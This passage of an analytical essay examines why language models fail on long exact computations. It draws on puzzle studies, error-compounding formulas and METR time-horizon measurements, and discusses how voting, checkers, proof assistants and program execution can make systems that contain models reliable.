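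Some systems leave the exact part of the work to a program. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that plays the 25 public games by writing Python search routines, which then plan a sequence of moves. It cleared 143 of the 183 levels, and on those it used a median of 0.77 times as many actions as people. Its score of 59.4 per cent isn't comparable with the official ones, because the public games are easier and the agent's designers could study them. As Rocha and colleagues recommend, the agent finds the rules by trial and inference and applies them with an exact program.

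None of these scores shows that a model is right on every input. In the games, a player that misapplies a rule can use the result of its move to correct the mistake. The model that names the winner of a shoot-out, or the assistant that works out a tax bill, usually answers once and gets no such feedback.

### Problems that mathematicians find hard

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest, research-level part. When the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model got about 5 per cent of it right, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no model had solved. The two scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch AI corrected the collection in June 2026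 and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

Solving these problems takes long combinations of ideas that are unlikely to appear together in any training text. But the problems are less direct evidence about new rules than the games are, because many textbooks already cover the definitions and methods of mathematics. A correct final answer also doesn't show that the argument behind it was sound.

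Open problems give better protection against remembered answers. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and a model that solves one for the first time cannot have copied the solution from its training text. Someone has to check that the problem was still open, because a solution may have gone unnoticed in an old paper.

A model can solve an open problem without being reliable enough for ordinary use. A mathematician can let it try a thousand times, discard 999 faulty proofs and publish the one that survives checking, which is as good as any other proof. Someone who asks a model about an insurance payout gets a single answer and usually can't check it, so that answer has to be right.

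## Tests of released models on long exact computations

The steps of long multiplication are known in advance, unlike those needed to solve an open problem in mathematics, and longer numbers only require more of them. Researchers can put the whole procedure in the prompt, so that the model has nothing to discover, and use a program to check every step of the answer. If the digits are random, the model is also very unlikely to have seen the answer before. A model that still fails has failed to carry out a method it was given.

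### Long multiplications and tall towers

Dziri and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), tested models on tasks such as multiplying long numbers. Another task was to choose the numbers in a list that have the largest total, without choosing two neighbours. From 8, 0, 6, 9, the model should choose 8 and 9. The models did worse as the inputs grew. Dziri and colleagues argued that models match fragments of computations from their training data, so they make mistakes when a problem needs fragments that weren't in it.

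*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested language models on puzzles that can be made any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Models trained to reason at length solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Telling them the solution strategy hardly helped.

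One of the two faults critics found in these tests is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more couples can't cross in a boat for three without breaking the rules about who may be together. The critics are right, so failures on those puzzles don't count against any model. But this fault affects only the river-crossing puzzles, and the Tower of Hanoi always has a solution.

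The critics also pointed out that the largest puzzles need more text than a model can produce. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. The objection is sound for towers of that size, but it can't explain failures on short answers. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked for only the first moves of a ten-disk solution, and accuracy still fell sharply, even though 200 moves take only a few thousand tokens. According to their fitted curve, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gets the first 100 moves entirely right about 74 per cent of the time and the first 200 only 20 per cent of the time.

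A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reported that the same models could write a short program that prints the complete solution. This changes how to interpret the earlier results without contradicting them. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) take it as a sign that the models understood the method but failed to execute it.

### A thousand moves without a mistake

As with the chains of Ran-Milo and colleagues, a small error rate per step is enough to ruin a long computation. If a model gets each step wrong with probability e, it completes L steps without a mistake with probability

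P = (1 − e)ᴸ

For the Tower of Hanoi this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Success if e = 0.1% | Success if e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | 4% |

If a model gets 0.1 per cent of moves wrong, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi falls from 88 per cent with 7 disks to 2 per cent with 12, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. A model that follows the right procedure but occasionally makes a mistake should therefore show a sudden collapse in success as disks are added.

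The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally likely to go wrong, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Without these assumptions, the average error rate is a poor predictor of success. If one particular move out of 1,023 always goes wrong, the average error rate is still about 0.1 per cent, but the model never solves the puzzle. If half of all attempts are free of errors and the other half have an error rate of 0.2 per cent, the average is the same, but the model succeeds 56 per cent of the time.

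### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli tested how accuracy falls as tasks get longer. They gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which reasoned in writing but did not use code. The eight tasks included reversing a list, adding decimal and binary numbers, multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers, and choosing non-neighbouring numbers, as in Dziri and colleagues' work.

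Several of the prompts contained the full algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. Its last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves, and a fixed cycle determines which peg it goes to. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would not have worked.

The formula for independent errors didn't fit the results well. Raju and Netrapalli's alternative starts from attention. Each step of a long sum depends on only a few digits, but they suppose that the model also gives a little weight to all the irrelevant ones. Since there are only ten different digits, the resulting errors tend to push in the same direction, and they grow with the length of the text. The model writes a wrong token only when the total error passes a threshold. With some further assumptions,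 including that the errors follow a bell curve, they get

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here a is the probability that the whole answer is right, c is the length of the task, r is the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The function γ(s, y) is the area under the curve tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ between t = 0 and t = y, and Γ(s) is the whole area under that curve, so a lies between 0 and 1. Because r and c appear only in the product rc², r must be a quarter as large for a model to be equally accurate on a task twice as long.

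For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, the best fit was r = 0.000075 and q = 3.0. The table compares the resulting curve with independent errors, using an error rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 moves:

| Moves requested | Fitted formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |

The fitted curve stays close to perfect for longer and then drops faster. On this account, the model is almost perfect on short tasks because it has to choose a definite token at each step, which removes small errors as rounding does.

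The formula fit most of the 24 combinations of model and task well but failed completely on one, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. They tested this with a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split the numbers into digits and follow fixed steps. Pro's accuracy then followed the formula. If they are right, Pro can follow a general rule for addition but doesn't consistently use one when it chooses its own method.

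They conclude that small random errors explain the collapse on long tasks better than a failure of reasoning does. The best evidence comes from the prompts that contained the algorithm, because models given those prompts didn't have to work out what to do. They also tested more directly whether irrelevant digits cause the errors. If so, labelling each digit with its place should help. They had Flash turn both numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that the digit in the hundreds place, for example, became the coefficient of x². With this prompt, Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary one. But the polynomial method also spells out more of the calculation, so the labels may not be the only reason for the better result.

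The good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because Raju and Netrapalli didn't measure attention in any of the models, and a version of the formula in which the errors partly cancel fits about equally well. They prefer their version because its values of q are easier to interpret. All three models did worse on binary addition than on decimal addition, though the binary rule is simpler. Having only two different digits might make confusion more likely, as the theory suggests, but binary sums are also much rarer in human writing.

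Dziri's fragments would also make accuracy fall with length, as rare parts do in Cunningham's lookup-table theory. A curve of accuracy against length therefore can't show whether an error is a slip or comes from a gap in what the model has learned. Giving the model the same step many times is more informative, because a slip should cause errors only on some attempts, while a gap should keep causing them.

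### Steps that go wrong again and again

Pushkin and Abbé did this with two puzzles. They put the solution strategy in the prompt, showed the model a single position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Each step was a separate request, so neither earlier mistakes nor a long text could affect the answer. They repeated each step 25 to 100 times.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8 per cent at every step, even with 12 disks. That is still far too high to complete the thousand or so moves of a ten-disk tower, but taking a majority vote at each move can reduce it. If the model is wrong 8 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 11 answers is wrong less than once in 10,000 moves. It would then solve the ten-disk tower about 92 per cent of the time. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a more elaborate form of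 voting to complete a tower of about a million moves without an error.

The other puzzle, Checkers Jumping, has a row of n red checkers and n blue ones with an empty cell between them. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding forwards or jumping over a checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting makes an error on such a step more likely. If 60 per cent of the answers give the same wrong position, the majority of 101 answers is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

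The success rates of GPT-5.2 on the whole puzzle show the effect:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Majority vote | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, and nearly always with 16. Noise that grows steadily with the length of the solution can't produce this pattern. Success depended on whether the solution contained one of the steps that GPT-5.2 often gets wrong. Other models had trouble with largely different steps, so a step's difficulty varies with the model.

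Most of the errors came from copying. The model chose a legal move but wrote the new position with one checker too few or too many in a long row of the same colour. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found the same weakness when transformers trained from scratch copied strings with repeated symbols. In the Tower of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which makes the positions easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers as well, but they haven't tested this.

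The model could do the steps it got wrong, although such errors look like gaps in what it had learned. At the hardest step of the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that position. When it started two moves earlier and wrote several moves in a row, it got the same step right every time. Neither a missing entry in a table nor a purely random slip would explain why its accuracy depended so strongly on where it began.

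Pushkin and Abbé's method, shown in the last column of the table, uses this. The model first gives several separate answers for the next move. If they disagree, it writes out eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. The method discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and counts the answers from the rest as votes until one leads by three. This raised o4-mini's score from 0 to 76 per cent with 13 checkers of each colour. But it takes a lot of computation; with 17 of each colour, GPT-5.2 used about 43 million tokens per solution, or some 135,000 per move.

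The smooth curves of Raju and Netrapalli may be compatible with these results. Their accuracy figures for sums are averages over random numbers, so any hard steps fall in different places each time and don't show up in the average. Checkers Jumping always starts from the same position, so its hard steps recur at the same points. The studies of arithmetic circuits left it unclear whether mistakes come from noisy parts or missing cases, and here both seem to contribute.

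### Nine puzzles at rising difficulty

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi. They gave the models each puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty and checked every answer with a program. The average success rate fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. They conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics.

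They argue that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. But the compounding formula, which they also use, predicts an abrupt fall in accuracy for a model that executes the right algorithm with a small error rate per step. The sudden drop therefore doesn't favour their explanation.

The design also makes it hard to tell why a model failed. The prompts gave the rules of each puzzle but no method for solving it. A Sudoku requires a search rather than a fixed sequence of steps, so a model can carry out each step correctly and still not find the solution. Utsho and colleagues also kept the same token budget at the higher levels and counted an answer as a "collapse" if the model didn't complete it within that budget. The old objection about output limits therefore applies to at least some of the collapses too.

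Skill at one kind of long computation seems to be a poor guide to skill at another. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80 per cent of its answers correct, but it failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube, but it failed early on several other puzzles. These results count against a single, general ability to execute any procedure, and they fit Raju and Netrapalli's finding that the noise value r differs from task to task even for the same model.

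### Writing a program and running it

If models understand a procedure and fail only in carrying it out, they should do much better when a computer carries it out for them. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested this with two models released that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (which they call Sol 5.6) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

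The task is like finding hidden rules about 12 switches. Each rule involves three of the switches and fires if it is active and all three are on. A row of data shows which switches are on, which rules are active, and whether the number of rules that fire is odd or even. Given the first g rules, the model has to find the three switches in the next one, using 32 rows in which that rule is active and no later rule is.

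Suppose a row is marked "odd" and two of the known rules fire in it. Two is even, so the unknown rule must have fired too, and its three switches must all be on in that row. The model can work out whether the unknown rule fired in each row, then look for the switches that are on in all the rows where it did.

The method is the same for any g, but the amount of work grows. About half the known rules are active in a typical row, so 32 rows take around 240 checks when g is 15 and around 4,000 when it is 255. There are 220 ways to choose three switches out of 12, so a guess is right less than half a per cent of the time. The numbers of correct answers were:

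| Known rules (g) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The score of 44 out of 50, or 88 per cent, counts as errors four requests that got no answer because the server was overloaded. Of the 46 requests that finished, GPT-5.6 Sol got 96 per cent right. All the requests without tools at the two larger sizes finished, so failed requests don't explain the low scores there.

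Opus 4.8's results without tools are about what a small error rate would produce. If it got one check in 500 wrong, and any wrong check spoiled the answer, it would succeed about 62 per cent of the time with 15 known rules, 2 per cent with 127 and almost never with 255. The comparison is rough, because some wrong checks do no harm and the model may have stopped checking and guessed on the longer problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all the short problems but almost none of the longer ones, which looks more like the threshold in Raju and Netrapalli's formula, though ten problems are too few to tell.

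Writing a program might help a model even if the program is never run, either by improving the model's reasoning or by giving it a chance to revise its answer. Koplow and colleagues tested this with two small Qwen3 models. Each model first solved a problem with 31 known rules by writing and running a program. It then got new data for the next rule. The working program was still in view, but the model could not run it. It could revise its answer three times. Accuracy was between 0 and 0.4 per cent, no better than guessing.

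A model can write a correct procedure that it can't reliably carry out. This is probably because a program that loops over the rows and the rules is equally short for 15 rules and for 255, while doing the work by hand takes thousands of steps. A model with a small error rate per step can get a short program right nearly every time and still have almost no chance of completing the calculation correctly by hand. Running the code took less than a second, and the larger of the two small models often used fewer tokens with tools than without.

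Zhang described a similar gap between explaining a method and answering immediately, and saw writing out the steps as a way around it. Here the models could write out their steps, but this wasn't enough on the longer problems.

### Whether a noisy executor has the function

A model that follows the right procedure but makes a slip doesn't compute the function exactly, though it may still have a general rule, like a person who forgets to carry a digit. The program Opus 4.8 wrote is a general rule, since it treats all rows and all sets of rules alike. But it produces the answers only when a computer runs it. Some other mechanism produces them when the model works alone, and the program doesn't show that this mechanism is also general.

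Similarly, someone who knows long multiplication will probably fail to multiply two six-digit numbers in her head. We still say she knows how to multiply, because we know why she fails (she can't hold all the digits in memory) and because paper fixes the problem. By the same standard, these models know how to find the hidden rule. The number of steps plausibly explains their failures, and nearly all of the failures disappear when a computer performs those steps.

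The comparison is a little generous to the models, because they can write down every intermediate result and read it again, much as a person can on paper. A fairer comparison would be with a person who has pen and paper and 4,000 checks to make. That person would also make mistakes, and might lose count when copying a row of 13 identical checkers, but could notice the problem and start numbering them. None of these four studies gave its tasks to people, so we don't know whether people or models would have the lower error rate.

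The comparison with people also fits some failures better than others. Random slips in the Tower of Hanoi are easy to see as mistakes in applying a known rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition errors are harder to see this way if its method changes with the length of the numbers, because then there is no single rule that it is failing to apply. GPT-5.2's errors on hard steps fall between the two. The model chooses the right move and can usually write down the new position correctly, but its accuracy depends on the position it started from.

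People also tend to know when a calculation is too long to do in their heads. Someone asked to make 4,000 checks mentally would refuse or use pen and paper. Utsho and colleagues list confident but invalid solutions among models' common failures at high difficulty, and a reader who sees only the final answer can't easily tell them from correct ones.

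## What the difference means for systems in use

People who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one have to rely on how often the system is right in general. Developers measure this by running the system on test inputs and counting the right answers. If it gets 99 per cent of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs right, its accuracy on all inputs of the same mix is very probably between 98.8 and 99.2 per cent. That figure is an average, so it doesn't limit the chance of error on a particular unusual input. It also holds only while people keep asking the same mix of questions, which, as György and colleagues point out, rarely happens in practice.

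### One clause in a storm policy

Suppose a home insurer uses a model to work out payouts. Customers normally pay the first £500 of the damage from each storm. But under one clause, if a second storm hits within 72 hours of the first, they pay the £500 only once. The model gets 99.9 per cent of ordinary claims right but gets every claim under this clause wrong, because it deducts the £500 twice.

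If s is the share of claims that fall under the clause, the overall failure rate is

F = (1 − s) × 0.001 + s × 1

The insurer tests the model on last year's claims. Only 0.5 per cent of them fell under the clause, so the failure rate is 0.6 per cent. Then several storms arrive in quick succession and the share rises to 5 per cent. The table shows what happens to this model and to a second one that makes random slips, equally likely on every claim:

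| Claims under the clause | Failures, model that misses the clause | Failures, model with random slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 0.6% |

Both models score 99.4 per cent on last year's claims, so the insurer can't tell from the score which kind it has. Counting the results for each clause separately would identify the first model, because a test of 10,000 claims includes about 50 under the clause and the model would get all 50 wrong. But someone has to think of the clause as a separate category beforehand, and a real policy has many clauses and far more combinations of them.

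### Task lengths at two success rates

It is hard to know which kind of failure is more common in real work, but METR, a research institute that tests AI models, has some relevant measurements. METR gives models tools, such as a program for running code, and sets them tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also times skilled people on the same tasks, or estimates how long they would take. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by the time skilled people need, at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

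METR (2026) estimates, from its original suite of 170 tasks, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes people 289 minutes. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the task length falls to only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simple model that predicts a much smaller gap. He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, as if every task were a chain of equally risky steps. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

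S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.322 × T. For T = 289 minutes, this is 93 minutes, more than three times the published 27 minutes. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would fail on about 6 per cent of 27-minute tasks, but on METR's curve it fails on 20 per cent.

Systematic failure would explain the difference. If the model always fails on 16 per cent of tasks, whatever their length, and has a constant failure rate per minute of task length on the others, its success rate is at most 84 per cent even on very short tasks and soon drops to 80. With a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon is then 27 minutes. This match does not confirm the explanation, because 16 per cent is the figure that makes the numbers fit, but it shows that a modest share of tasks the model always fails would be enough to produce the difference.

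Later measurements on METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks also fall short of the prediction, by varying amounts:

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 42 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 70 | 231 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 350 | 90 | 113 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 960 | 186 | at least 309 |

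### Other explanations for the gap

The gap may come partly from the way METR fits its curve. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that the 80 per cent horizon isn't an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable values, its midpoint and its slope, so results on long tasks also affect the estimate for short ones. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve a lot, because it would otherwise predict almost certain success there.

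METR (2026) later counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. This nearly doubled the 80 per cent horizon, to over two hours, but lowered the 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved the model's record. Errors in the task lengths also push the 80 per cent figure down, and about a fifth of individual human times are off by more than a factor of three.

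Another possibility is that the failure rate changes with the length of the task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

Here λ sets the general level of risk. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Every model had a κ below 1, usually about 0.6. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that this result overturned his earlier hypothesis. With κ at 0.6 and a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon would be about 44 minutes, which accounts for much, but not all, of the gap.

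A falling failure rate could mean that a model that gets through the early steps has understood the task and will probably finish. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same kind of curve, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and the easy ones keep it up at long lengths. METR's data compare different tasks of different lengths, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

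### The same task again

Repeating a task is more informative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3 per cent of the tasks. The actual figure was about two thirds, so most of the uncertainty was about which tasks GPT-5 could do at all.

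This is good evidence that failures are systematic, but it doesn't show that they are permanent or that the model lacks a general rule. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a task would fail six times in a row about a quarter of the time. Repeated failures can also come from unclear instructions or a faulty scoring program. Newer models overcome some consistent failures. On one public machine-learning task, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6, released about three months later, succeeded every time. On another public task, both always failed.

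METR thinks some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more, but current measurements are not good enough to establish reliability at that level. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. If 2 per cent were broken, no model could reach 99 per cent at any length. Ord points out that curves that fit the existing data about equally well give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

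The mix of tasks matters as much here as it does for the insurer. METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. In his November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work than the benchmarks suggest. He attributes the gap to the benchmarks' bias toward tidy tasks that a program can mark. Staff may also give a model different work as it improves, which would make the trend in such figures hard to interpret, but METR accepts the difference between tidy and messy tasks.

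### Leaving the exact part to something else

A system can give exact results even if the model inside it doesn't, provided something else handles the part that must be exact. The most familiar way to do this is to have the model write a program and let a computer run it. This removes slips in long calculations, as in the experiment by Koplow and colleagues with hidden rules, but not misunderstandings. If the model writes a payout program that deducts £500 for every storm, the computer will make the same mistake on every claim under the clause. The mistake is easier to find, though, because a person can read the program, and correcting it once corrects all later claims.

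A second arrangement is to check each answer and discard those that fail. How well this works depends on both the model and the check. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right and f the chance that a wrong answer passes, and assume that right answers always pass. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the model is right 90 per cent of the time and the check misses one wrong answer in 100, only about 0.1 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. But if the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts on a hard problem, the same check accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. Retrying until an answer passes then mostly produces wrong answers that the check missed. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, every accepted answer is right, however poor the model, and the system can fail only by producing no answer.

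Checking each step instead of only the final answer saves much work on long problems. Koplow and colleagues describe a theory by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, called the Diligent Learner, in which a model proposes one step at a time and a validator rejects the bad ones. If one proposal in five is good, each step takes five attempts on average, so a thousand steps take about 5,000. Without the validator, the chance of a thousand good steps in a row would be practically zero.

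The theory requires the chance of a good proposal to stay well above zero as the work gets longer. In Koplow and colleagues' experiment, it did so only when the model could run code. Without code, a validator would have rejected nearly every proposal on the longest problems, making the search very slow. Checking individual steps also can't reveal that every step addresses the wrong question.

Majority voting requires no way to check answers, only a way to compare them. It removes errors that vary between attempts but not those that all attempts share, as Pushkin and Abbé found with checkers. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks METR used, so even a perfect method of choosing among its attempts would not have helped on those tasks. Voting across different models should help more, to the extent that their errors differ.

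### Proofs and tests

In mathematics, a proof assistant provides the kind of exact check that makes f zero. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if it is written in a formal language and each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The same model produced OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Koplow and colleagues cite the claimed solution as a sign that models can reason beyond their training data. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors.

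For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, a reader doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning or ask whether it has a general method for proving theorems. The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as written in words. For example, in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 when both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can state and prove something other than what they meant. For the other manuscripts, an expert has to check every line of the argument for mistakes.

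Most software has no such proof. When Jarred Sumner and his colleagues ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust, they checked the result with a set of tests (Sumner described the port in July 2026). Porting is unusually well suited to testing because the old program already defines the right behaviour, so anyone unsure what the new version should do with an input can run the old one and compare.

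Tests of a ported program cover a finite list of inputs, so the port can agree with the original on all of them and differ elsewhere. Random inputs reveal common differences quickly but rare ones hardly ever, for the reason given in György and colleagues' theorems on random examples. Tests written for the old program may also miss the new one's typical mistakes, since programmers tend to write tests where they have had trouble before. Passing every test can therefore be very good evidence that a port is reliable without being evidence that it matches the original exactly.

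### Putting a request into formal terms

A program or a proof is exact only about the formal problem it is given, and most requests arrive in ordinary language. György and colleagues explain why a learned system should translate these requests into formal problems. People phrase the same thing in many ways and leave out what seems obvious. From "all buildings have windows", anyone would conclude that their house has windows, but a formal system can't do so until someone adds that a house is a building. Writing down every such fact by hand soon becomes unmanageable.

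The translator is itself a model trained on examples, so it brings back the problem that the exact solver was supposed to remove. György and colleagues cite results in which models translated 76 per cent of statements correctly on familiar material and 46 per cent on unfamiliar material. Even a perfect solver working from these translations would solve the right problem only that often. The figures are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably do better.

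In the storm clause, "within 72 hours of the first" could mean 72 hours from the start of the first storm or from its end. A model has to choose one reading to write the program, which then applies that reading to every claim without flagging the ambiguity. The text doesn't determine which reading is right, so someone at the insurer has to decide, however well the model has learned. A sensible precaution is to have the model write the program twice and look for claims on which the two versions disagree. This finds ambiguities that the model resolves differently each time, but misses those it always resolves the same way.

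### When approximation is enough

Many requests, such as the summaries that Schlangen discusses, have no single right answer, and a slightly worse answer is still usable. The same is true of stories and draft letters.

A task can have many acceptable answers and still be hard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR, including some on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks have no exact function to learn, and no program can check the answers, so neither exact learning nor a proof assistant would help.

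When answers are either right or wrong, how much approximation a user can accept depends on the cost of a mistake. If using the model saves £5 per claim and a wrong payout costs £500 to put right, the insurer saves money overall if fewer than 1 per cent of payouts are wrong. At last year's failure rate of 0.6 per cent, it gains £2 per claim. At the stormy winter's rate of 5.1 per cent, it loses about £20 per claim. If a mistake cost £50,000, the failure rate would have to be below one in 10,000, and a test of ordinary size couldn't establish that.

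Reliability matters less when a model's output is easy to check. A programmer who asks for a chart can see at a glance whether it is roughly right, and can ask again if it isn't. But checking tends to get harder as models take on longer work. METR warns that a model needing half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more labour.

### Whether rare errors matter

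Many engineers would say that all practical reliability works this way. People also make mistakes, and METR mentions research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks at between one in 200 and one in 100. Banks and hospitals handle this by having a second person check the important steps, and nobody asks a clerk to prove that she will add every pair of numbers correctly. On this view, a model that makes fewer mistakes than the clerk is already an improvement, and practical work doesn't require exactness.

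The comparison with clerks is fair for random slips but weaker for systematic errors, because copies of one model misread the same clause in the same way. A second copy that checks the first is therefore likely to miss the error, whereas clerks misread different clauses in different ways and a colleague often notices. Volume also matters, since a system that takes ten million actions a day would fail about ten times daily even at a failure rate of one in a million.

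People also sometimes choose inputs to exploit a model's errors. If the model overpaid claims under the storm clause by £500 instead of underpaying them, customers who found out would have a reason to make their claims fit the clause. An attacker who finds a weakness can make a rare input common, so the average error on past inputs is a poor guide to safety, and the worst-case error is a better one.

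György and colleagues add that a designer who accepts some failures has to decide which ones, and they think this question has no perfect answer. With flawless deduction, the designer would no longer have to choose which errors of deduction to accept. This is the strongest practical reason for their goal. But a system that reasons perfectly from a false report or a badly chosen aim can still do great harm.

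The safety argument also doesn't require the model itself to be exact. A bank can let a model propose payments and have an ordinary program refuse any that exceed a fixed limit or go to an unapproved account. These restrictions then hold for every input, including those an attacker chooses, as long as the program is correct and the model can't bypass it. But the program can enforce only rules that someone has managed to write down. It can't tell, for example, whether a £900 payment to an approved builder was for work he actually did.
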